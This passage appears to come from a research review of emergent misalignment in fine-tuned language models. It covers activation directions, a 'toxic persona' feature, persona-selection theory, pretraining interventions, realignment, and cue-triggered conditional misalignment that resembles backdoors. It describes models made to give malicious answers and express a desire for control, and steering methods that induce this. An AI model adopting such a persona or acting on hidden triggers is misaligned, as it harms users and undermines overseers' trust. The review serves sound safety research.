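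In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training data contained nothing objectionable. One dataset, for example, contained advice to researchers to keep and share their data. After training, the models gave similar advice about the private data of mobile app users, and the rate of misaligned replies to such questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2%.

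The test prompts had activations similar to those of the training prompts, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. Adding the training prompts' average shift to an unmodified model's activations also caused misaligned replies, far more often than adding a random vector did. Bakman and colleagues made the two sets of activations less similar during training by subtracting a multiple of the test prompts' average activation from the training prompts' activations. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. The models also learned the training data somewhat less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may account for part of the reduction.

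The attempts to prevent the spread fit the idea of a missing gate. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably prevent it, but adding 50 good answers about private data returned the rate to its original level. Prevention apparently required examples in which the new behavior was wrong, on prompts similar enough for the shift to affect them.

### The "toxic persona" feature

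These experiments show how a shift can spread, but not which directions are involved in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues searched for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Joad and colleagues used to compare refusals. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of the base model, which it described using a dictionary of 2.1 million features with only 64 active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The search had four steps:

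1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after narrow fine-tuning, and computed how much each feature's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token. They adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the replies were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.
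4. They subtracted the same directions from the activations of the misaligned models.

The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature had also become more active in every misaligned model they examined, and the size of the increase was enough to distinguish all of them from the aligned models.

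The suppression is better evidence than steering the original model into misalignment, because Wang and colleagues picked the ten features for their ability to do that. A direction picked that way might have had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but this is unlikely because subtracting it reduced misalignment in separately trained models.

Some evidence also suggests that the feature tracks more than bad scores. It was not very active in the models that Wang and colleagues trained on human-written answers. Those models' supposedly misaligned replies were often nearly incoherent and less clearly malicious.

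The feature can also change before behavior does. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once bad examples made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data. The early rise in activation would correspond to an increase in the toy model's score too small to produce malicious replies.

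However, one feature does not explain everything. The other nine included several related to sarcasm, and different features caused different kinds of misconduct. The toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's mix of misconduct matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues also stopped at ten features, so that number does not measure how many dimensions misalignment has.

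### Do different datasets produce the same direction?

If misalignment depends on a few directions that the model already has, fine-tuning on different data should move its activations along the same ones. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The researchers also found separate directions for specific kinds of misconduct. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

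Li and colleagues dispute how general this is. They point out that the datasets others had used, which cover bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, all consist of people asking for advice and getting it. They extracted directions the same way from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, but included other kinds of training data. One dataset trains a model to have unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and the tastes as code with the same content.

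Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) made a similar comparison in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets. They compared activations for harmful and harmless replies to 350 questions about discrimination, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. The table gives average similarities across layers from both studies.

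| Study | Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
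| Li and colleagues | Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen | Medical, financial and sports advice | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen | Medical advice and legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen | Legal advice and security advice | 0.81 |

In both studies, training on advice from very different fields produced similar directions. Even the harmless data on unpopular tastes produced nearly the same direction as bad medical advice. The similarity does not hold when the training data are code. Moving the same content from its original format to the other one also reduced the misalignment rate, by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested.

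Li and colleagues also tested whether removing a direction found with one dataset helps a model trained on another. They used copies of Olmo trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code.

| Direction removed from the medical-advice model | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the medical-advice model's misalignment. If both datasets had moved the model along one general direction, removing either direction should have reduced misalignment. The increase is therefore good evidence against a universal direction, although it comes from a single transfer between two copies of one model, and misalignment was low to begin with. The result also doesn't show whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting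 and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes controls that could test this. It compares each steering result with those from a random direction, one at right angles to the original, and one from the wrong layer or source model. An effect counts as specific only if every control produces less than half of it.

Li and colleagues reject a misalignment direction shared by all training data, but they do not reject describing misalignment with a few dimensions. In another experiment, they appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, which greatly changed how malicious the replies were. In Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the usual misalignment direction did not predict these changes (correlation −0.06). A direction fitted to the effects of the insecure-code training on other prompts predicted them fairly well (correlation 0.55). A single direction can therefore help predict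 the behavior of one fine-tuned model without applying to others.

Weckauff and colleagues found some shared structure even across formats. They trained probes to detect harmful replies from one fine-tuned model's activations and tested each probe on the other models. The probes did better than chance in all 30 pairings, including those with the insecure-code model. This is a weak test, because a probe can pass it when two models share only part of their structure.

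### What a low similarity does not rule out

A low cosine similarity shows that two fine-tuned models moved in different directions, but they may still produce the behavior through the same dimension. Suppose that malice in the toy model depends on w = (1, 1), so the later layers add the two coordinates to get the malice score. One dataset moves the activations along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, but moving one unit along either raises the score by 1.

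The same example can reproduce the odd result of the removal test. If an activation is (3, −1), its malice score is 2. Removing the second direction changes it to (3, 0) and raises the score to 3. Nobody has shown that this happened in Olmo, but the possibility means that a failed transfer does not by itself rule out a shared readout.

Research on steering other behaviors also suggests caution about cosine similarity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether vectors that make a model perform a particular task still worked with a different prompt template from the one used to obtain them. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in success. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that one vector worked on a second set of questions although it did not resemble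 the vectors from other sets. In another model, a group of moderately similar vectors had no effect on behavior.

The way researchers compute the directions may also make them differ. If the misaligned replies of models trained on insecure code contain more code than their aligned ones, subtracting the averages gives a direction that partly represents code. A direction from an advice model would not contain that part, so the two directions could differ more than the misalignment in the two models does.

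### Overlapping features

The superposition account that Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues proposed in 2026 can explain how misalignment spreads beyond the narrow fine-tuning task without assuming a single misalignment direction. In that account, a model has more features than it can keep at right angles, so strengthening one feature also strengthens those with similar directions.

Let f₁ be the direction of a feature that insecure code activates, and f₂ the direction of a feature for harmful advice, both of length 1. If fine-tuning adds b f₁ to the activations, the reading along f₂ rises by

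b(f₁ · f₂).

If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, strengthening the first by 5 strengthens the second by 1.5. A feature at right angles to the first does not change. The effect on other features therefore grows with their similarity to the first. Different datasets can start from different features and so produce different directions.

Crowding alone would not make the overlaps large. If two million directions were scattered at random in a space of 5,000 dimensions, hardly any pair would have a cosine similarity above 0.1. An overlap of 0.3 between the directions for insecure code and harmful advice would therefore probably reflect a relation the model learned in pretraining. The account depends less on crowding than on which features are close together in the model, and explaining why malice spreads instead of something harmless requires measuring those features.

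Some measurements point to such clusters. The ten features that Wang and colleagues selected were significantly more similar to one another than random features were, and the features for different kinds of sarcasm were especially similar. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits in several model families. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have positive similarity with one another and negative similarity with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. In a model with this pattern, training that makes the assistant more sycophantic would also tend to make it less honest, even if no example in the data was dishonest.

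### Refusal and misalignment need not share a direction

Evidence that a few dimensions control refusal and a few control misalignment does not show that they are the same dimensions. Suppose that in the toy model, refusal depends on the activations through a vector r, and malice through a vector m. An update bv then changes refusal by b(r · v) and malice by b(m · v). If r = (1, 0) and m = (0, 1), moving the activations by (−3, 0) removes refusals without adding malice, and moving them by (0, 3) adds malice without removing refusals. Both changes are easy to make and affect every prompt.

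If the two vectors overlapped, lowering refusal would also raise malice somewhat, and vice versa. For example, with m = (−0.6, 0.8), the move that lowers refusal by 3 raises malice by 1.8. Fine-tuned models behave more as if the vectors did not overlap. GPT-4o kept nearly all its refusals after training on insecure code, and Betley and colleagues' jailbroken models showed almost no malice. A small overlap is still possible, because a score can rise without producing bad replies, as the toxic-persona feature did when only 5% of the data were bad.

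A direct measurement would compare the refusal direction with a misalignment direction from the same model and layer. Few such comparisons appear to have been published, and the available evidence is indirect. Orgad and colleagues found that disabling the weights for harmful replies did not reduce emergent misalignment. This suggests separate mechanisms, but the weights they disabled are not the ones for refusal. Giordani found a direction common to toxic replies and insecure code, but that direction does not isolate refusal either.

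Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature activates strongly on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and especially on those that ask it to play a character. Malice and the failure to refuse might therefore share a feature in these cases. But a role that ignores rules is often also malicious, so the feature could be activating on the character in the prompt and have no effect on refusal itself. Steering with the feature while measuring how often the model refuses plain harmful requests would help to separate these explanations.

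For now, the account is more convincing as an explanation of how both results can be true than as evidence that they share a cause. Refusal and malice can each depend on a few dimensions even if the two sets of dimensions are mostly separate.

### Values that are broad but easy to switch

If a trained value is a position along a few directions that many prompts share, it can influence replies on every subject and still be easy to reverse. It applies broadly because many prompts use those directions, and how long it lasts under further training depends on how much training it takes to move the activations along them. In that case, removing a behavior with a short round of fine-tuning is poor evidence that the behavior was only a habit of wording, because a general disposition could take just as little training to reverse.

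This possibility also limits what developers can infer from broad good behavior. A model may be honest about medicine, law and car repair because one direction affects all three. Testing it on more subjects would confirm that its honesty is broad but reveal little about how much training it would take to reverse that honesty. In the toy model, one small update can turn good scores on a thousand prompts into bad ones.

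However, the evidence does not support a single direction that controls all of a model's values. Bakman and colleagues found three misalignment directions, for gender equality, privacy and physical safety, that were nearly at right angles to one another, and each kind of training mainly affected its own domain. Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behavior was also nearly at right angles to the direction for how a model rates itself. For more than 90% of the test questions, their models trained on bad legal and security advice gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. Yet when asked which of two described AI systems they resembled, the same models always chose the aligned one.

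## Whether fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining

If a few directions affect many behaviors at once, something must have grouped those behaviors, and on the selection account it was pretraining. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, so it learns to imitate many characters. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training then makes the model likely to play one of them, the Assistant, and refines that character.

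If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, we can predict the effect of training on a reply by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, and a malicious person would also give bad advice about money or marriage. Switching characters takes little training because the model can already imitate both, and many behaviors change together because they belong to the same character.

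### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis / its probability under the other).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after post-training, the odds that a model plays a malicious character rather than a careful one are 1 to 9,999. The careful character mistakenly gives bad medical advice in 1% of replies, and the malicious one gives it in 50%. Each example of bad advice then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Suppose also that when a user asks how to earn money quickly, the malicious character gives a harmful answer 40% of the time and the careful one 0.1% of the time.

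| Examples of bad medical advice | Probability of the malicious character | Probability of a harmful answer about money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 37% |

Three medical examples have changed the prediction about money, although none of them is about money. If the user had asked for bad advice, say for a quiz, both characters would be about equally likely to give it, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code has little broad effect when the user asks for insecure code.

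Adding a third character changes the outcome. Suppose that a careless character starts out ten times as likely as the malicious one, gives bad medical advice just as often, and gives harmful answers about money as rarely as the careful one. The careless and malicious characters fit the examples equally well, so the malicious one stays a tenth as likely as the careless one however many examples there are. The probability of a harmful answer about money therefore levels off just below 4%. This could explain why misalignment rates usually stay far below 100%, and why training on vulnerable code that human programmers wrote, mostly by mistake, caused almost no misalignment.

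Real fine-tuning needs many more examples than the invented model does, which switches after three. Models trained on 500 examples of insecure code showed little misalignment. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the account, in which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictive model on new evidence, and consider it somewhat too strong.

### The opening of a reply as evidence

The same reasoning could explain why safety training is shallow. The first words of a reply are evidence about who is speaking. If a reply begins by agreeing to a harmful request, the speaker is probably one who complies, so Marks and colleagues expect the model to keep complying, since a refusal would be out of character. Shallow alignment and broad generalization would then both result from the model inferring a character, from the start of the reply in the first case and from the training data in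 the second.

Selection among characters neatly unifies the two findings, but it isn't needed to explain the refusals. Base models complete a refusal once someone has started it for them, and they would do so even if they had learned only that sentences tend to agree with the ones before them.

### What post-training adds to the characters

If post-training mainly selects among characters learned in pretraining, the characters it produces should already exist in the base model. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found an "Assistant axis" in activation space, with the Assistant at one end near helpful, professional human characters. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models.

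Post-training does appear to add some new features. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, a little under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusal, false information or chat-format markers. Arditi and colleagues, however, inferred that the refusal direction exists before safety training. The two results are compatible if base models already represent harm and post-training creates some of the mechanisms for refusing.

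In another experiment, post-training did more than select which character speaks in the reply, since trained preferences also affected how the model continued a user's message. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stopped it just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant help with a mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs, its base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A model that only modeled text containing a well-behaved Assistant should not predict that coins will land the way the Assistant prefers. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

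### Misalignment from examples in the prompt

If fine-tuning examples select a character by serving as evidence for it, examples in a prompt should be able to do the same without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* credits Afonin and colleagues (2026) with showing that a few misaligned examples in a prompt can cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Lost safety training cannot be the cause, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

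To test whether reading harmful text is enough to make a model misaligned, the researchers put the same eight harmful answers into prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, either as an assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions. Presenting the answers as earlier replies rather than documents raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points for reckless financial advice and 31.6 points for reckless sports advice. The rate with documents stayed below 1%. The gap hardly shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

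They then varied the presentation of the financial answers further.

| How the prompt presents the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |

Harmless documents with the same instruction produced no misalignment, so the effect requires both harmful content and an instruction to continue it. The selection account fits this pattern, because a document alone gives little evidence about which character will speak next. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following also fits, because a model that follows instructions will sound reckless when told to imitate reckless text.

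In a more informative comparison, the researchers placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and in both cases asked the model to continue the pattern. With financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time when the answers came from the assistant and less than 2% of the time when they came from the tool. Only the assistant's own earlier turns are evidence about the assistant. However, Gemini followed the pattern about equally in both cases.

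Two other results fit the account poorly. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between earlier replies and documents, and a set of smaller open models did not show one consistently, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Under Bayes' rule, more evidence for a bad character should strengthen the shift. A separate safety response may interrupt this process, but then something other than the selected character determines the reply.

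### Predicting misalignment from the pretrained model

If the characters come from pretraining, the pretrained model should help predict which prompts will draw misaligned replies after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. They ran each test prompt through the base model, measured its activations along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict how harmless the replies to that prompt would be after narrow fine-tuning. On prompts left out of the fitting, the regression explained 27% to 48% of the variation in harmlessness. It did better for models trained on financial advice than for one trained on insecure code.

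The assistant's activations before the narrow fine-tuning predicted the scores about as well. The information is therefore present in the pretrained model and survives post-training, as the selection account requires. But it may concern a prompt's subject rather than characters, since activations encode the subject and some subjects offer more opportunity for a harmful answer than others. Overlapping gradients would also make the effect depend on the prompt.

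Zhang and colleagues also compared the harmlessness scores themselves, which run from 0 to 100, with 100 for a harmless reply. On their two larger sets of questions, a prompt's score in the base model and its score in the misaligned model had an average correlation of about 0.30. A correlation of that size accounts for only 9% of the variation. Their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on insecure code, show how the two scores can diverge.

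| Question | Base model | Assistant | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model would wish for | 90 | 100 | 78 |
| What to do when bored | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| Views on gender roles | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| Complaint about a husband | 68 | 99 | 94 |

The fine-tuned model was more harmful than the base model on the first two questions and much less harmful on the last two. Restoring the base model's behavior would not produce this pattern. A base model answers a complaint about a husband as all sorts of people on the internet might, while the fine-tuned model still mostly answers as an assistant, sometimes a hostile one. The comparison is rough because the base model needed a different prompt format and hardly follows instructions.

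The researchers then asked whether training could have found another solution that fits the narrow data equally well but leaves other behavior unchanged. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. In general, runs that fit the bad advice better were less aligned. The researchers looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. With only 24 test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. On the largest question sets, it fell to between 1.5 and 4 points, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

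We would expect this result if a bad character best explains the bad advice. But the search was narrow, because every run used the same data and starting model, and nothing in the training rewarded good behavior elsewhere. Changing the learning rate affects how training reaches a solution more than which solution it reaches, so there may be other solutions that nothing in these runs favored.

### Changing the pretraining data

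A more direct test is to change which characters appear in a model's pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

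Each test question describes a situation, such as designing a successor system, and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers wrote the documents around one set of questions and held back a second set. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions that the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
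| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AI systems had a large effect, even in situations the stories did not cover. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the ordinary model's baseline of 45% may reflect the lack of a firm disposition more than a bad one. Choosing an action from a list is also very different from taking it.

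All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. More than two million training conversations had not removed the difference left by pretraining. But only about 150,000 of those conversations concerned safety, and they focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content. The test concerns deception and power-seeking, so post-training had done little to discourage the tested behavior directly.

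After post-training, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. This result is harder to explain if post-training only selects among available characters, because making the bad ones more prominent should not have helped. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behavior more easily when the model has already learned it well.

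The results on later training are mixed. Tice and colleagues report that the effect of pretraining persisted through harmless tampering with the models' capabilities, but that pretraining on stories of aligned AI did not reduce emergent misalignment. The second result need not count against the selection account, because the Bayesian example predicts something similar. If pretraining made the malicious character a hundred times less likely at the start, the switch would come little more than one example later, because each example multiplies the odds by 50. Changing how strongly the model associates bad advice with malice would help more than strengthening its initial preference for a good character.

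Regular safety reflection changes pretraining in another way. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add a verdict, safe or unsafe, after each one. After an unsafe verdict, they inserted a marker that ends the text, to teach the model to stop. In their artificial world of drugs, adding verdicts worked much better than rewriting the harmful texts to call the behavior dangerous. After harmless fine-tuning, the model trained on the rewritten texts still complied with 62.0% of harmful requests.

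They also pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text, and report that the verdicts lowered harmful compliance after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. This effect can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the fine-tuning examples that turned these models into assistants also contained verdicts. The method also teaches a habit of checking, which any character could have, and the tests measure compliance with harmful requests rather than malice. The results are therefore evidence that a behavior practiced throughout pretraining can be more durable, but they provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning selects among characters.

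### Whether it is a change of character at all

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues dispute that narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They compared three ways of making four models misbehave: fine-tuning them on insecure code, instructing them to be evil, and putting eight examples of evil replies in the prompt. For each method, they again correlated the evilness of a reply with the distance between its prompt and the insecure-code training data. Negative values mean that evilness fell with distance.

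| Source of the misbehavior | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Only fine-tuning made misbehavior fade with distance in all four models, though instructing Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern. The comparison may somewhat favor fine-tuning, because the researchers appear to have reused the layers from their main analysis, where the correlation after fine-tuning was strongest.

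A defender can reply that an instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas a fine-tuned model must infer the likely character from each prompt. A prompt that resembles the training data would make the bad character more probable. This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means abandoning much of the original claim, because behaviors would then change together only among similar prompts. It is also hard to reconcile with the third row, because if examples in a prompt and examples in training both select a character, they should produce more similar patterns.

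A simpler explanation than characters may predict the same results. On this view, behaviors that occur together in pretraining text have overlapping representations, so training on one strengthens the others. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They attribute this to a character who lives in that century. But old bird names and old facts also occur in the same books, so correlation would be enough to explain the result.

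The evidence for characters is clearer when the training contains no examples of the behavior. In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), which Marks and colleagues describe, a model read many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no German replies. It must have connected a description of a speaker with how to speak as that speaker. The stories about AI systems in Tice and colleagues' study may have worked the same way. Overlap between behaviors does not explain such learning unless the model also represents whose behaviors they are.

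A character should also be reasonably consistent, but the evidence suggests that these models are not. GPT-4o trained on insecure code refused nearly all harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions. An assistant that harms its own users but won't help anyone else do harm is conceivable, but nobody would have predicted it. Weckauff and colleagues' models gave harmful replies and still identified with the aligned AI system. Directions taken from one misaligned model can also fail to transfer to another. Separate but partly correlated traits would fit these cases at least as well as a single character does.

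When a model contradicts itself within a reply, or complies because of a meaningless string of text, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is still imitating the Assistant but doing so badly. That may be true, but if their account can explain inconsistency as poor imitation, it needs independent evidence of which character the model was imitating. They present the account as a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is.

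### Depth in what pretraining makes available

If the selection account is even partly right, a well-behaved assistant is one of many characters its model can produce, and post-training has mainly determined which one usually appears. The assistant's good behavior could be broad and detailed, because the character includes much that nobody trained directly, and still be easy to replace. The characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, and the associations it learned between kinds of behavior, would be more durable. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change how likely each character is to appear much more easily than it can remove a character or break the association between careless advice and malice.

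"Pretraining" here may refer to a kind of data more than to a period. In one version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added their stories of aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, using a tenth as many invented documents. After post-training, that model did nearly as well as the one that had seen such stories throughout, choosing misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. A model can thus learn about characters from documents late in base-model training and still retain what it learned through ordinary post-training. But if this takes so few documents, later training on other documents might change it just as easily.

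## How easily broad misalignment is reversed, and what remains

If training on a few thousand examples can replace an assistant's usual character with a worse one, a little more training might restore the original. Realignment means fine-tuning a misaligned model further to restore acceptable behavior. Realignment experiments measure how durable emergent misalignment is, much as other fine-tuning experiments measured the durability of refusals.

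### Realignment with benign data

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o made misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The 0.1% came from a single ambiguous reply. The paper reports 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, although 35 steps of four make 140. By any of these counts, the repair used at most a thirtieth as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment.

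The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject reverses the earlier fine-tuning, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

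Askin and colleagues tested realignment by fine-tuning each misaligned model on good replies from every combination of their three domains and four tasks. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it. Misalignment had spread mainly to similar tasks, so realignment seems to have generalized more evenly than misalignment did. But rates near zero leave little room for differences, which may exaggerate the contrast.

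They also repaired models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's next-token probabilities. An aligned teacher could repair a misaligned student even when both processed the same misaligned replies that had caused the problem. Every distillation method they tried brought the students close to their original behavior.

Misaligned teachers had a weaker effect on aligned students. In Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers' average misalignment rate was 83.3%, while their students' rates ranged from 57.6% to 71.5%, depending on the method. Some of these runs filtered openly misaligned replies out of the data, but transfer was also incomplete without the filter. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training explains the asymmetry. If so, narrow fine-tuning leaves much of that training in place, and a little good data is enough to make it effective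 again.

Realignment can also change how models describe themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than they did before the fine-tuning or after realignment. This is only weak evidence that realignment repairs a model thoroughly, because Weckauff and colleagues found that how a model describes itself can differ from how it behaves.

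### Repeated cycles and the length of replies

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a repaired model can become misaligned again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle starting with safe advice. Throughout training, they measured misalignment on the eight standard questions.

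In Rao and colleagues' initial results, misalignment fell sharply after about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. Their abstract says that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but they do not state how many examples the repair then needed.

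Length could matter for at least two reasons. A longer answer contains more tokens, so each example trains the model more. It could also teach the model a longer, more careful style, which might persist through the next round of training. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The result weakens the claim that a few dozen good examples can repair a misaligned model, and it removes the evidence that repair protects a model from becoming misaligned again. It may also affect Wang and colleagues' result, since their health advice could have differed in length from the insecure code. Rao and colleagues did not repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment, and they used one model and mainly one dataset.

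They also tested a proposed internal sign of misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* had reported a sudden turn in the path of training near the point where misalignment appeared. If v_t is a vector of adapter weights at step t, the measurement is the cosine similarity between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t.

The value is −1 when training moves in a straight line and +1 when it reverses direction. Rao and colleagues found a spike around step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. In later rounds the value rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. Changes in the size of the gradient were no more reliable. These results count against using either measurement as a warning sign. Rao and colleagues did not test Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature, so the results don't show whether that feature could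 serve as one.

Rao and colleagues call emergent misalignment a brittle, surface-level phenomenon. Their experiments support "brittle" better than "surface-level". They reproduced the misalignment and showed that its durability depends on incidental features of the data, but a change that is easy to reverse can still have affected much of the model while it lasted.

### Cues that bring misalignment back

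A repaired model may still have conditional misalignment, which the standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations, and models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. They also trained models on insecure code first and on ordinary helpful conversations afterward. The table gives misalignment rates with and without a cue.

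| Model and training data | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A mention of fishing, seafood or the maritime industry | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same request | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
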